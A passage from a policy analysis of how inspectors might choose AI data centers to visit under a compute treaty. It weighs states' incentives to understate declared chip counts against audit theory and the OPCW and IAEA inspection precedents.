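Under the game-optimal rule in the ten-site example, inspectors would ignore the six sites with 50,000 chips or fewer. By Shavit's figures, 50,000 H100s could do at most about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If sites could not work together, ignoring these six would be defensible only under an agreement whose limit was at least that high. If they could, their 200,000 chips could do about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and the limit would have to be at least that high instead. In general, ignoring a group of sites is defensible only if together they could not carry out the smallest violation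 that matters before someone noticed it by other means.

MIRI's limit fails this test by a wide margin, because even 32 H100s, twice MIRI's threshold for declaring a site, could reach the limit in a year. An inspectorate enforcing it would have to keep almost every declared site in the draw, for instance by setting a minimum selection probability for each.

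## Why a state gains by understating a site's size

The calculations so far took every declared size as true. But the rule n·x/X works on whatever number the state writes down, and a smaller number brings fewer visits. The case for expecting states to write down smaller numbers rests on four premises:

1. The chance of a visit rises with a site's declared size.
2. The state writes the declaration.
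3. A visit costs the state something, because it exposes secrets or because the state has something to hide.
4. Without a visit, the inspectorate may not notice that a declared size is too small.

If all four hold, a state gains by understating a site unless it expects a penalty that outweighs the gain.

### What the largest site gains

Suppose the state omits some of site A's 400,000 chips from its declaration and declares the other nine sites correctly. If it declares z thousand chips at A, the declared total is 600 + z thousand, and with two visits A's selection probability is 2z/(600 + z).

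| Declared size of A | Chips hidden | Selection probability | Chance of no visit in five yearly rounds | Hidden chips found per round, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 86,000 |
| 50,000 | 350,000 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 54,000 |
| 25,000 | 375,000 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 30,000 |

Under equal-chance selection, A would have a selection probability of 0.20 whatever size the state declared for it. Under proportional selection, A's probability falls below 0.20 if the state declares fewer than about 67,000 chips there, because A's declared size is then below the average for all sites. Proportional selection, which was meant to send inspectors to A four times as often as equal-chance selection, would then send them there less often than equal-chance selection does.

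The last column assumes that a visit to A uncovers every hidden chip. Even so, the average number found falls once the state hides more than about 225,000. Hiding another chip gives inspectors one more to find but makes them less likely to visit and find the others. If the state has already hidden 300,000 chips and hides another 1,000, the extra chips add about 290 to the average find, and the lower chance of a visit subtracts about 730. Under equal-chance selection, hiding another 1,000 would always add 200. Proportional selection therefore gives a state that has decided to hide chips a reason to hide most of them.

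Understating a site's size also makes inspectors less likely to find other violations there. If the state runs a banned training job at A, declaring 50,000 chips for the site lowers the probability of an inspection from 0.80 to 0.15.

### How well the premises hold

Declared size affects a site's chance of a visit only if inspectors choose among sites. MIRI's continuous monitoring covers every declared site, so a state has no selection probability to lower, though it could still keep a small site off the register. Scher and colleagues compare this monitoring with the rule that American meat plants cannot slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is on site. A small understatement may also gain nothing at a certainty site. With three visits per round, A would have to hide more than 100,000 chips before its probability of selection dropped below one.

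Having the state write the declaration is a design choice. If inspectors tracked chips from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, they would know how many chips a state had received. A state that left 350,000 chips off A's entry would have to declare them elsewhere, and inspectors could find them missing there. But factory monitoring does not cover chips sold before it began, and until inspectors have counted those, they have to start from the state's own figures.

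The burden of a visit is harder to judge. An honest state may even welcome inspectors, because their reports show other governments that it is complying. The burden may also be small at an ordinary commercial site whose owner already lets customers and contractors in. But a state that minds visits to just one of its ten sites still has a motive to understate that site's size.

The premise that nobody would notice is the most doubtful for a site as large as A. According to Baker and colleagues, satellite images, news reports, social media posts and documents from suppliers of specialised data center parts could expose hidden computing without a routine visit. They also suggest checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. At about 1.45 kilowatts per chip, the ratio at Microsoft's H100 building in San Antonio, A's 400,000 chips would need around 580 MW, and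 a site with 50,000 chips would need about 73 MW. An analyst with a satellite image of the cooling equipment would be unlikely to confuse the two.

The state could get around this by keeping the understatement within the error of outside estimates. Most of Epoch's power estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4. If A declared 286,000 chips, too low by that factor, its selection probability would be 0.65. The state could also say that the rest of the power goes to other work, such as Bitcoin mining. Baker and colleagues think verifiers would be suspicious of some excuses, such as a major AI company's claim to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulation.

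If the agreement measures size in H100-equivalents, the state could declare slower chips than it has. By Globaia's figures, Meta's Gallatin site has about six times as much computing power per megawatt as Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, so a state could greatly understate a site's computing power even if outsiders estimated its electrical power correctly. Outside evidence would probably catch a gross lie about the electrical power of a very large site, but it is much weaker against lies about which chips are inside or about small sites that few analysts watch.

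### How large the penalty has to be

Let c be the cost of a visit to the state and F the penalty for understatement. If the state declares A truthfully, inspectors come with probability pₜ, and the state's expected cost is pₜ·c. If it understates A, they come with the lower probability pᵤ and expose the understatement with probability d. The state's expected cost is then pᵤ·c + pᵤ·d·F. Honesty is cheaper when:

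F × pᵤ × d > c × (pₜ − pᵤ)

To deter understatement, the penalty times the chance of being caught must exceed the cost of a visit times the fall in selection probability. If a visit always exposes the understatement, the penalty must be at least 1.8 times the cost of a visit to deter A from declaring 100,000 chips, 4.2 times to deter it from declaring 50,000, and 9 times to deter it from declaring 25,000. If inspectors find the hidden chips only half the time, these figures double. No fixed penalty deters every understatement, because the required penalty grows without limit as the declared size approaches zero.

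If outsiders have a 10 percent chance per round of exposing the understatement without a visit, the penalty needed to deter declaring A at 25,000 chips falls from one worth 9 visits to one worth 4.2. A penalty worth 8 visits then deters any understatement of A, however large. A modest chance of outside discovery deters understatement more than a modest increase in the number of visits, because that chance doesn't fall as the declared size falls.

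If the state loses only some confidentiality and staff time in a visit, a penalty eight or nine times as large as that loss seems feasible. But suppose that A is also the site of a banned training run. The loss from a visit then includes whatever punishment follows if inspectors discover the run, and the penalty for the false declaration would have to be several times larger than that punishment. The condition is therefore hardest to meet for states hiding the most serious violations.

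Larger penalties can make up for fewer inspections. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper on checking people's self-reports, gives a numerical example in which the best audit probabilities fall as the penalty rises. Between states, this works only if the penalty is credible.

### Understatement too small to punish

Inspectors counting hundreds of thousands of chips would have to allow for honest mistakes. Suppose the agreement ignores any difference of up to 5 percent. A state that declared 380,000 chips at A would face no penalty, so the left side of the condition would be zero while the right side would still be positive. A's probability of selection would fall from 0.80 to 0.776. If the state also overstated the other nine sites by 5 percent, A's probability would fall to 0.75, also without penalty.

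This gain carries no penalty but is small, and inspectors would still visit A in three rounds out of four. A state could gain much more by exploiting disagreements over how to measure a site. Counting superchips at A and single GPUs elsewhere, for example, would lower A's probability of selection to 0.50. The state could defend that count as an honest reading of a loosely worded rule. It could similarly defend reporting the capacity installed at the last update, even if the site had since doubled. For a penalty to deter a state, the agreement has to define size precisely enough for inspectors to show that a declaration is wrong.

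### One draw for the world or a quota for each state

The state's gain also depends on whether the inspectorate draws from one worldwide list or gives each state its own number of visits.

Suppose each state has a fixed quota of two visits. Halving all its declarations would change nothing, since selection depends only on each site's share of the declared total. If the state understates only A, declaring 50,000 chips, it still receives two visits, but they become more likely to fall on the other sites. B's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.62, and those of C and D rise from 0.20 to 0.31. The state gains only if it minds a visit to A more than a visit to the sites that take A's place, so a state that objects equally to visits at every site has no reason to understate. In the deterrence condition, c is then the difference between how much the state minds a visit to A and how much it minds a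 visit to those other sites.

Now suppose three states each own a copy of the ten sites, and the inspectorate chooses six sites to visit from a single list. With honest declarations, each state expects two visits. If one state halves all its declarations, it expects 1.2 visits and the other two expect 2.4 each. If it instead understates only A, declaring 50,000 chips, A's probability of selection falls to 0.11 and the state's expected number of visits falls to 1.47.

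In the single draw, one state's understatement shifts visits to the honest states, which gives them a reason to understate as well. If all three halve their declarations, each gets two visits again, and every number on the register is wrong. Fixed quotas remove this incentive, but someone has to set them. If a state's quota depended on its declared total, the state could again reduce its visits by halving every figure.

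### Decoys, splits and mergers

A state could also lower A's probability by overstating another site. If it declared D, which has 100,000 chips, at 400,000, A and D would each have a probability of 0.62. But inspectors visiting D would find three-quarters of its declared chips missing, and 50 checks would be practically certain to show it. Declaring D at 900,000 chips would lower A's probability only to 0.44, and inspectors would visit D in every round. A larger overstatement makes inspectors more likely to visit the site where they can discover it, while a larger understatement makes them less likely to.

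A decoy works better when the declaration is true or at least arguable. If the agreement counted the power of whole sites, a state could include halls that do no AI work. The ten sites need about 1,450 MW at San Antonio's ratio. If the state added a 245 MW Bitcoin operation, the size reported at Lake Mariner, to one of the smaller sites, A's probability would fall from 0.80 to 0.68 and every declared figure would be true.

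Splitting a site can reduce the chance that inspectors reach forbidden work even further. If the state lists A as 16 separate sites of 25,000 chips each, each has a 0.05 probability of being drawn, though the 16 probabilities still add up to 0.80. Suppose the forbidden work is in one of the 16 and inspectors may enter only the part they drew. Their chance of reaching the right part in one round falls from 0.80 to 0.05, which is lower than the 0.08 A would get by falsely declaring just 25,000 chips.

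Splitting a campus into smaller sites hurts the search for hidden chips and misuse, for which inspectors may need to see the whole campus. It doesn't affect the search for missing chips if inspectors check the same number of chips per visit, because each declared chip's chance of being checked stays the same.

A state gains from merging two sites into one entry only when the combined entry becomes a certainty site. With four visits per round, inspectors visit both A and B every round. If the state listed them as one site of 600,000 chips, inspectors would make one certain visit instead of two. An agreement would need a definition of a site that the state could not adjust to its advantage, and a rule on how much of a site inspectors may see in one visit.

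### What auditors know about understated accounts

Financial auditors use the proportional rule, which they call monetary-unit sampling. The auditor draws individual pounds or dollars from a company's recorded total and checks the accounts they belong to. The auditor is therefore eight times as likely to check an account recorded at £400 as one recorded at £50. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020), in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, call an item overstated when its recorded value is higher than its correct value, and understated when its recorded value is lower.

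Sampling in proportion to size works well for finding overstatement because an account can't be overstated by more than its recorded value. An account's chance of being checked is therefore always at least proportional to its error. According to Horgan, auditors like the method because it leads them to the items with the greatest potential for major overstatement. Horgan's audits of two real sets of customer accounts found errors in 5.5 and 8 percent of the sampled accounts, and all of the errors were overstatements. In the second set, three-quarters of the accounts with errors were worth nothing.

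If auditors sample accounts in proportion to their recorded value, an account worth £400 but recorded at £50 has one-eighth the chance of selection it should have, and an account left out of the records has none. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed American companies, warns that sampling recorded items cannot detect understatement caused by omitted items. It tells auditors to sample from a source that would include them. Shipping documents can reveal unrecorded sales, for example, and later payments can reveal unrecorded debts. The closest equivalents for data centers would be chip makers' delivery records and electricity bills.

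Lakis and Masiulevičius (2017), in *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method*, add that auditors use the method for assets but not for liabilities, where the risk of an incomplete list is great. A company that wants to impress lenders will overstate its assets and understate its debts. A state facing inspection has a similar reason to understate its chips, so inspectorates would be borrowing a method that auditors avoid for this kind of account.

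The analogy is weaker once inspectors arrive. An unrecorded sale may leave no trace in the accounts an auditor checks, but an inspector will notice 400,000 chips at a site declared to have 50,000. For large understatements, then, almost all of the difficulty is in getting inspectors to the site.

Finding a large understatement can also distort the estimate of the national total. AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition*, a trade reference page, warns that large understatements in a sample can lead to invalid projections. If A declared 50,000 chips and inspectors found 350,000 more, the usual formula would divide the 350,000 by A's selection probability of 0.154 and give an estimate of about 2.3 million hidden chips nationally, even though the state has only a million chips in total.

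### Why tax theory favors auditing low reports

Income tax resembles the data-center case more closely, because taxpayers gain by reporting less. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, compare random audits with a cutoff rule, under which the tax authority audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody else. The cutoff rule always does at least as well as random audits. If the tax and the fine are fixed sums, it is the cheapest policy that leads people to report truthfully.

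Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science (1986) explained an odd consequence of this result. People with incomes below the cutoff know they will be audited, so they have no incentive to lie, and auditing them brings in no extra revenue. The authority must audit them anyway, because otherwise people with high incomes would start reporting low ones.

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) treats the problem more generally. A tax collector knows how wealth is distributed across a population but not how much any one person has. The collector announces a tax for each level of reported wealth, a probability of auditing each report, and the amount it will take after an audit. In every efficient scheme of this kind, people who report more wealth pay more tax and are less likely to be audited, and the collector never audits the highest report.

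In one of their examples, half the people have wealth of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3, and an audit costs 1. The scheme that raises the most money, net of audit costs, audits three-fifths of the people who report 1, one-fifth of those who report 2 and nobody who reports 3. The taxes are 1, 2 and 2.2. Someone with wealth of 3 who tells the truth keeps 0.8. Reporting 2 would leave that person with 1 four times out of five and with nothing after an audit, an average of 0.8. Reporting 1 would leave 2 with probability two-fifths, also an average of 0.8. The audit probabilities are just high enough that lying gains nothing.

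Border and Sobel stress that low reports, not low wealth, trigger audits, and that there is no reason to audit a report that no one would be tempted to make falsely. This is why an auditor should sometimes check high reports instead of low ones. In the example in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, the auditor checks the two higher of three reports and never the lowest, apparently because the people reporting receive a payment instead of owing a tax.

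An inspectorate worried only about understatement should therefore visit sites declared as small more often than those declared as large, and proportional selection does the opposite. But the tax result does not fully apply to inspections, because a tax collector gains nothing from auditing a rich person who has reported honestly, while an inspectorate does gain from visiting a correctly declared large site, where chips may be missing or doing forbidden work. Detecting those violations favors visiting large sites more often.

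If the rule instead favored inspecting small declarations, states would gain by overstating their sites' size, though inspectors would find that easier to detect. Border and Sobel suggest a compromise in which tax collectors first group people by observable traits, such as occupation or address, and then audit the low reports within each group. An inspectorate could likewise look for sites that declare few chips for the size of their cooling plant or power line.

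Their model also depends on assumptions that would be only partly true of an inspection agreement. In the model, audits reveal a person's wealth without error, but inspectors can miss a locked room. The collector can take everything a liar has but no more. Without that limit, the collector could threaten enormous penalties and hardly ever audit. Penalties under an agreement would also be limited, by what other governments were willing to do.

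Border and Sobel also assume that the collector keeps its promises. Brigands would find this hard, because an efficient scheme sometimes requires them to audit a village and then take nothing. The two speculate that brigands might swear by a vindictive god or set up a bureaucracy to hold them to their promises. An inspectorate bound by treaty to a published draw is in a better position, because it cannot skip visits that it expects to turn up nothing.

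The promise to take nothing comes from another feature of these schemes. People found honest in an audit pay no more than they would have without one, and often less, so honest people like being audited. A state that benefited from every clean inspection would have less reason to understate its sites.

### Spanish firms below a monitoring threshold

The best evidence on how people respond when reporting a larger size brings closer monitoring comes from Spain. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) studied firms with reported revenue around €6 million a year, the threshold above which a special unit of the tax authority monitors them. Firms on either side face the same tax rates and must report the same information, but the special unit has more and better-qualified auditors per firm. The threshold had not changed since the government set up the unit in 1995.

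The working paper that preceded the article, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), covers 285,570 firms with reported revenues between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. It counts firms in narrow revenue bands, fits a smooth curve to the bands away from the €6 million line, and uses the curve to estimate how many firms would have reported each revenue without the line. Far more firms reported revenues just below €6 million than the curve predicts, and fewer reported revenues just above it.

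On average, firms near the line lowered their reported revenue by about €94,000, or 1.6 percent. Many did not react, but among those that did, the average reduction was between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6 to 8.7 percent. The shortage of firms above the line disappeared at about €6.5 million, so there is no sign that much larger firms pretended to be small.

Some of these firms might really have sold less to stay under the line. The working paper argues that this cannot fully explain the bunching, because firms' reported spending on materials, as a share of revenue, drops sharply as revenue crosses the line, while the wage share jumps. That pattern would appear if firms below the line exaggerated their purchases and hid part of their payroll, but not if they had only cut output. The paper also checks whether a lower corporate tax rate for small firms could explain the bunching, and finds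 no sign that firms reacted to it.

The reaction was stronger in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, such as heavy manufacturing and wholesale, than among shops, restaurants and hotels. Sales to businesses leave invoices that auditors can match with the buyer's records, so a closer look threatens these firms more. Similarly, the better the records that inspectors of AI chips can use on site, the more a cheating state might gain by keeping them away.

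The Spanish tax agency has also documented firms that moved part of their business into a new legal entity. The working paper cites research from Japan on firms that posed as several small firms to avoid registering for value-added tax. Both practices resemble listing one data center as several.

In Spain, a firm with revenue of €6.2 million could drop below the special unit's threshold by hiding a little revenue, while a firm with €20 million would have had to hide most of it. Proportional selection has no threshold, so each chip left off the declaration slightly lowers the chance of a visit. Large sites therefore have a motive to understate their size that large Spanish firms lacked, and the Spanish evidence may underestimate how much they would hide.

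Still, the percentages give a sense of scale. If the state understated A by 8.7 percent, the top of the Spanish range, A's selection probability would fall only from 0.80 to 0.76. But Spanish firms had to name their customers and suppliers to the tax authority, whose computers compared the two sides of each transaction. People are much less honest about income that nobody else reports. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) write that the undeclared share of such income in Italy and Denmark may well exceed 40 percent. Understating A by 40 percent would lower its probability to 0.57.

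## Size-weighted inspection in the chemical and nuclear treaties

Two treaties tie inspections to what governments declare about their facilities. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors choose most of the factories they visit by a weighted lottery. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the amount of nuclear material at some plants limits the time inspectors may spend there. The chemical lottery, which began in 2000, is the closest existing model for choosing AI data centers by lottery.

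### What chemical inspectors choose from

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance with the convention in 193 member states. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, visit four kinds of industrial site. Three of them handle chemicals on the treaty's lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no use outside weapons, Schedule 2 chemicals have small-scale legitimate uses, and industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The fourth kind is "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), ordinary plants that make organic chemicals on none of the lists but could switch to making ingredients for weapons. OPCW (2025) gives the figures for 2024:

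| Kind of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

The biggest differences in these shares come from how dangerous the chemicals are, before any weighting by size. A Schedule 1 site was about 13 times as likely to be inspected as an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). At the 2024 rate, the average OCPF would be inspected once every 32 years.

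The convention requires the Secretariat to choose OCPFs at random, weighted by three factors: a fair geographical spread of inspections, what the Secretariat knows about each site and its activities, and proposals from member states. No site may receive more than two inspections a year. A country's combined OCPF and Schedule 3 inspections in a year may not exceed three plus 5 percent of its declared sites of those two kinds, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and a country with 340 or more can receive up to 20.

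### From a draw of countries to a draw of sites

The treaty does not specify how to turn the three factors into probabilities, and governments argued about it for years. *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018) describes the history. When OCPF inspections began in April 2000, the Secretariat drew a country and then a site within it, using a formula with a geographical part and a technical part. From 2002 to 2007, it gave every country the same chance of being drawn in the first step.

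The equal-country draw spread visits across many countries, but it gave individual sites very unequal chances of inspection. With about 100 visits a year and 77 countries that had sites open to inspection, each country could expect roughly 1.3 draws a year. If a country had only one site, inspectors would go there about once a year. If it had 500, each site could expect a visit about once in 385 years. A government that wanted to use an ordinary chemical plant for weapons would therefore have faced a much lower risk of inspection there if its country had a large chemical industry.

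Governments proposed several replacements, including one from the United States and Switzerland in 2004 and another from the Dutch diplomat leading the talks in 2005. Both included nomination points, which states could use to make the sites they chose more likely to be inspected. The member states could not agree on how nominations should work. In May 2007, the OPCW's director-general, on his own initiative, announced a simpler method without nominations that would start in 2008.

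Since then, the Secretariat has drawn sites directly, in one step. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the formula. For site j in country i, the chance in each draw is:

probability = ½ × (gᵢ / Σg) × (1 / nᵢ) + ½ × (tᵢ / Σt) × (Aᵢⱼ / ΣAᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of sites country i has in the draw, Aᵢⱼ is the relevance score of its site j, and ΣAᵢ is the total score of its sites. The country gets gᵢ = 1 + √nᵢ/2 geographical points and tᵢ = 1 + √(ΣAᵢ)/2 technical points. Dividing these by Σg and Σt, the totals for all countries, gives the country's geographical and technical shares. Its sites split the geographical share equally and the technical share in proportion to their scores.

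The square roots keep countries with large chemical industries from receiving most of the visits. A country with four sites gets 2 geographical points and a country with 400 gets 11, so having a hundred times as many sites brings only 5.5 times as many visits from that half of the formula. The square root here settles a dispute between countries, whereas the square-root rule from airport screening shortens the average search for a violation at a random location.

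Within one country, the formula mixes equal-chance and proportional selection. If one state owned all ten sites in the earlier example and the score were the number of chips, two draws would give site A a probability of 0.5 and site G a probability of 0.125. Under proportional selection, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.05. A would be four times as likely as G to be visited, compared with 16 times under proportional selection.

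### The relevance score

At a review conference in 2008, member states noted that it would be desirable to direct OCPF inspections to the facilities that matter most to the convention. The 2011 revision, which took effect in January 2012, was meant to do this without asking governments for more information. It changed the relevance score and added selection pools. The new score, called A15, has five factors, and Gülay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, a presentation by two OPCW officials, write it as:

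A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make organic chemicals outside the schedules | Their number, raised to the power 1.5 |
| M | Yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes, 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
| G | Type of product | 1, 3 or 7, depending on the product code |
| P | Whether any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if so, otherwise 1 |
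| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years, otherwise the number of years divided by ten |

Only N and M measure size, and both depend on what the state declares. A site with twice as many plants scores 2.8 times as high. But M is highest for medium-sized production, and a site making 50,000 tonnes a year gets the same M as one making 500.

G and P, which describe the chemistry, also depend on the declaration, and only A comes from the OPCW's own records. Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine matter because nerve and blister agents contain them. The Secretariat revised the values of G in 2011 to match what inspectors had found relevant on earlier visits.

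Suppose a site has four plants, makes 5,000 tonnes a year of products with a G of 3, and uses phosphorus in one plant. If inspectors have never visited it, its score is 8 × 3 × 3 × 7, or 504. A site with one plant that makes 50,000 tonnes a year of a simple solvent with a G of 1 scores 1. If selection were proportional to tonnage, inspectors would be ten times as likely to visit the second site as the first.

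An AI agreement could build a similar score from the number and type of accelerators, the speed of the links between them and the kind of work a site does. Chemical inspectors can give size little weight because the same tonnage can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the plant makes. In AI training, computing power is more directly related to the harm, so size would deserve more weight.

### Pools within each country

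The second change in 2011 was to sort the sites before drawing. In each country, the Secretariat takes the sites that inspectors have never visited, ranks them by score and divides them into thirds. The highest third goes into pool A, the middle into pool B and the lowest into pool C. It then combines each pool across countries. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.

The Secretariat first sets aside some visits for pool D. It assigns 85 percent of the rest to pool A, 10 percent to B and 5 percent to C, a split it chose after running simulations. Pools A, B and C are about the same size, so an average site in pool A is about 17 times as likely to be drawn as one in pool C. Within each pool, the Secretariat uses the formula above.

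Pool D received 5 percent of the visits between 2005 and 2011. By 2015, its share was 20 percent, and the Secretariat planned 135 first inspections and 34 repeats for that year.

Because sites are ranked within each country, a site's pool doesn't show how relevant it is compared with sites elsewhere. A plant with a score of 50 could be in pool A in a country with little chemical industry but in pool C in a country with many complex plants. The ranking also limits what a government can gain by understating its sites. If it understated them all in the same proportion, they would keep their order and stay in the same pools, losing only some technical points.

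### What the draws have selected

The Secretariat publishes notes on how well the method works. According to OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), which covers the inspections planned for 2022, the median score was 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C. About 70 percent of all inspections came from pool A.

The pools direct visits toward high-scoring sites. Sites with a score of 100 or more made up 22 percent of all sites open to inspection in 2022, but 40 percent of those in the inspection plan. That share is well below the 54 percent that the Secretariat forecast in 2011. One likely reason is that inspectors visited many of the high-scoring sites in the early years, which moved those sites into pool D.

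Within a pool, the score has little effect. The Secretariat compared the sites in pool A with the ones it drew from that pool:

| Score | In pool A, 2021 | Drawn, 2021 | In pool A, 2022 | Drawn, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 14% | 24% | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 100 | 52% | 38% | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 34% | 38% | 37% | 42% |

Low-scoring sites were selected more often than their share of the pool would predict, and medium-scoring sites less often. The 2023 report concludes that relevance has no significant effect on selection within a pool.

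The formula suggests this is because the rule that protects small countries from being ignored outweighs the rule that favors relevant sites. Suppose one country has a single site in pool A, with a score of 10, and another has 350 sites there, with an average score of 100. The single site gets all of its country's 1.5 geographical points, while each of the 350 sites gets about 0.03. The single site also gets 2.6 technical points, while a site with a score of 100 in the larger country gets 0.27. The single site is therefore at least nine times as likely to be drawn, although its score is a tenth as high.

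These two aims conflict in any worldwide draw. The member states want at least 50 percent, and if possible 60 percent, of the countries with inspectable sites to receive a visit each year. The plan for 2022 covered 42 of 79 countries, or 53 percent. Asia and the group of Western countries had about 90 percent of the OCPFs and received 83 percent of the planned visits.

The country caps also change how inspections are distributed, because the Secretariat gives the remaining visits to other countries when a country reaches its limit. In the 2022 draw, the correlation between the number of sites selected in each country and the number it had open to inspection was 0.98 before the Secretariat applied the caps and 0.89 after.

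Chance also affects how many inspections a country receives. In 2022, countries with between 105 and 160 sites were due to receive anywhere from two to nine inspections. A government that received nine while a similar neighbor received two might suspect bias, even if the draw was fair.

In 2019, after some governments complained about frequent repeat inspections, the Secretariat changed the method to make inspectors less likely to return to a site soon after a visit. Planned repeats fell from 34 in 2020 to 16 in 2022. The Secretariat also counts a site that handles several kinds of chemical as already inspected if inspectors have visited it under another part of the treaty. Reducing repeat visits makes the burden on companies fairer, but it weakens deterrence, because a plant manager knows that inspectors are unlikely to return to a recently inspected site for some years. An AI inspectorate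 that copied this approach would show a state which data centers were safest for forbidden work.

By 2022, three-quarters of the countries had few or no sites left that inspectors had never visited, and another 15 were close to that point. Only four or five countries will still have many, and each can receive at most 20 visits a year. A worldwide draw of AI data centers would face this problem from the start if most of the sites were in the United States and China, because a cap of 20 visits per country would limit inspections more than the budget did.

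The convention's budget has also been tight. The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 in each of the first two years of the pandemic, and 200 in 2024, and it plans 210 for 2026. India's statement to the member states, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), urges a return to 241 in 2027. In 2024, the Secretariat and the member states were still discussing how well the OCPF selection method performed. The 2011 method was introduced only for use until governments agree on a permanent one.

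### Testing the country weights

Sengupta and Hassan asked whether the square root in the OPCW's formula is a good choice. They looked only at the geographical half of the formula, which determines how a country's chance of being drawn depends on its number of sites. Governments had debated this without an agreed way to compare the options, so the two statisticians proposed comparing them by the expected number of countries in which inspectors find at least one violation. They count countries instead of violations because one discovery would already justify closer inspection of that country.

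Their model gives each visit the same small chance of finding a violation, whatever the country or site. They explain that they chose this for mathematical simplicity and "political correctness". They applied the treaty's caps and used the number of sites that 77 countries had declared by December 2006. The table shows the results when each visit has a 1 percent chance of finding a violation:

| A country's weight in the draw | 100 visits | 150 visits |
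|---|---|---|
| Same for every country (the 2002–2007 method) | 0.949 | 1.342 |
| 1 + √n/2 (the method since 2008) | 0.978 | 1.433 |
| Best power of n | 0.979 | 1.435 |
| Best possible weights | 0.982 | 1.446 |

The best power of n was generally about 0.5, the square root. With 100 visits, the 2008 method does 3 percent better than the equal-country method, and the best possible weights add less than half a percent more. With 150 visits, the gains are about 7 percent and 1 percent. Sengupta and Hassan conclude that the 2008 change was an improvement but left some room for more.

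The differences are small because the model gives every visit the same 1 percent chance of finding a violation. With 100 visits, inspectors would find one violation on average, so no rule could score above 1. A rule loses points only when it finds a second violation in the same country or draws more visits for a country than the cap allows. The equal-country rule loses points mainly by exceeding the cap, since many small countries can receive no more than two or three visits. In practice the Secretariat reassigns such visits to other countries, so the real difference is probably even smaller.

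The square-root rule does well here because of the caps on visits to each country. Without them, the equal-country rule would score best, since each additional visit to the same country adds less to the chance of catching it than the last. The caps make it worth sending more visits to large countries, which are allowed to receive more. This is also why the best weights stop rising at 340 sites, where a country's cap reaches 20 visits.

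So the result supports the OPCW's choice in its own situation, but it is little help in deciding whether to weight data centers by size. The model assumes that a country with 500 sites is no more likely to have a violation than a country with one, and that all sites are equally suspicious. If violations were spread evenly over chips, large countries and large sites should get much more weight than a square root gives them.

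### Ceilings on inspection time in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's rules limit how long inspectors may spend at nuclear facilities, not which facilities they may visit. Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's 1972 model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sets the limits. They depend on the type of facility and on E, the greater of the amount of nuclear material it holds and the amount it processes in a year. E is measured in "effective kilograms", which give more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, while a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4 percent counts as 0.04², or 0.0016.

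| Type of facility | Maximum routine inspection per year, in person-days |
|---|---|
| Reactors and sealed stores | 50 |
| Other facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is higher |
| All other facilities | 100 + 0.4 × E |

These limits apply to facilities with more than five effective kilograms. Smaller ones receive at most one routine inspection a year.

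Only the second formula has a square root. A plant with 900 kilograms of plutonium may receive up to 900 person-days of inspection, and one with four times as much may receive up to 1,800. Plants with less than 225 kilograms all have a limit of 450, so even a small one can receive close attention. The third formula rises linearly with E from a fixed base. A fuel factory that processes 500 tonnes of 4 percent uranium a year has an E of 800 and a limit of 420 person-days. A factory twice that size has a limit of 740.

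In all three formulas, a larger facility gets less inspection per kilogram than a smaller one of the same type. This makes sense if some of the work, such as reviewing the accounts, does not grow with the plant and inspectors check only a sample of the material. It also protects operators of large plants from having inspectors around all the time.

The limits are maximums, and the IAEA decides how much inspection to do below them, partly based on the type of material and how good the state's own accounting is. For an AI agreement, the closest parallel would be a limit on the number of inspector-days at each data center, separate from the rule for choosing which ones to visit. Such a limit might reassure companies that worry about their secrets. But if it depended on declared size, a site whose size was understated would get shorter visits as well as fewer of them.

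### Do states understate to avoid visits?

Both regimes give states some reason to declare less than they have. Under the OPCW's score, the site in the earlier example would fall from 504 to 63 if the state declared one plant instead of four, and to 72 if it concealed the phosphorus. A site that makes 9,000 tonnes a year could also cut its score by two-thirds if it declared 11,000, because M is lower above 10,000 tonnes. False declarations like these could move a site from pool A to pool C.

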